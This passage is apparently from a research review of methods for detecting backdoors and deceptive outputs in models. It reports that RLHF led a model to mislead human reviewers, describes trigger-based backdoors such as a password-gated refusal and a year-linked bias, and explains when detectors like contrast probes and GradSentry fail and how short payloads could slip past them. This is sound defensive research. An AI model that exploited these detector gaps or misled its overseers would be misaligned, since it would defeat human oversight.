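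Later results support that warning. EleutherAI found a contrast probe weak on its quirky models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested a similar probe on errors that nobody had planted. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of, human reviewers accepted 47.9% of the model's wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The probe did little better than chance at finding the model's errors, even after the researchers replaced the single direction with a small neural network and chose the best settings. Some of those errors may be ordinary mistakes, though, with no unusual mechanism for a probe to find.

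In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on backdoors in six open models, using 50 yes-or-no questions. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67, and individual results ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. They got better results by starting from a known backdoor, a jailbreak that makes the model comply with harmful requests. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features that changed most in a model with this backdoor, then trained a classifier on those features. Its AUROC averaged between 0.60 and 0.81 across backdoors, including the jailbreak itself.

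### When each substitute should fail

Functional attribution uses a trusted set and the model's loss instead of a pool. Fifty trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 attack. But the trusted set has to cover the model's normal mechanisms, because a harmless input that uses a new mechanism will also have low correlations. A slightly modified score separated CIFAR-10 photographs from very different images with an AUROC of 0.90, so a harmless new topic could cause many false alarms.

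The trusted set must also be clean. When 5% of it carried the same trigger as the test inputs, the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. The method should also work less well when an anomaly depends on the same parameters as normal behavior. The triggers that Huang and colleagues built from the target class's own features might produce such anomalies.

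GradSentry relies on a property of gradients, and that property may largely reflect the length of the answer. The gradient of the output matrix is a sum with one term per token,

Σ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

where pₜ is the model's predicted distribution for token t, yₜ marks the correct token, and hₜ is the representation. Each term has only one nonzero singular value. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, an answer of T tokens has at most T nonzero singular values, and its score can't exceed log T / log 16. For six tokens the limit is 0.65, so such an answer can never pass the default cutoff of 0.7.

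Every attack that Zhao and colleagues tested used the same false output, an invitation to click on a link, which probably adds about a dozen tokens. A payload of one wrong word could score low, and a long clean answer could score high. When an attacker mixed in more of the legitimate answer, they still found all the poisoned examples, but those examples kept the link. They don't establish whether an attacker could optimize the entropy directly.

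A contrast probe relies on prior knowledge of the behavior, so it should fail when the behavior isn't the expected kind or when the sign of its direction is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.11 on a model that refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password. The direction separated prompts with and without the password well, but it ranked the password prompts as less suspicious. This ranking is arguably correct, since the password restores normal behavior, but the probe's AUROC for the same kind of backdoor in the other five models was between 0.46 and 0.66. Without labels, an overseer can't tell whether a direction is reversed or useless.

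Knowing about other backdoors may not help either. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 with Israel-related content. The model then favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The features shared by their other backdoors barely responded, and the only two features that reliably controlled the bias were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content.
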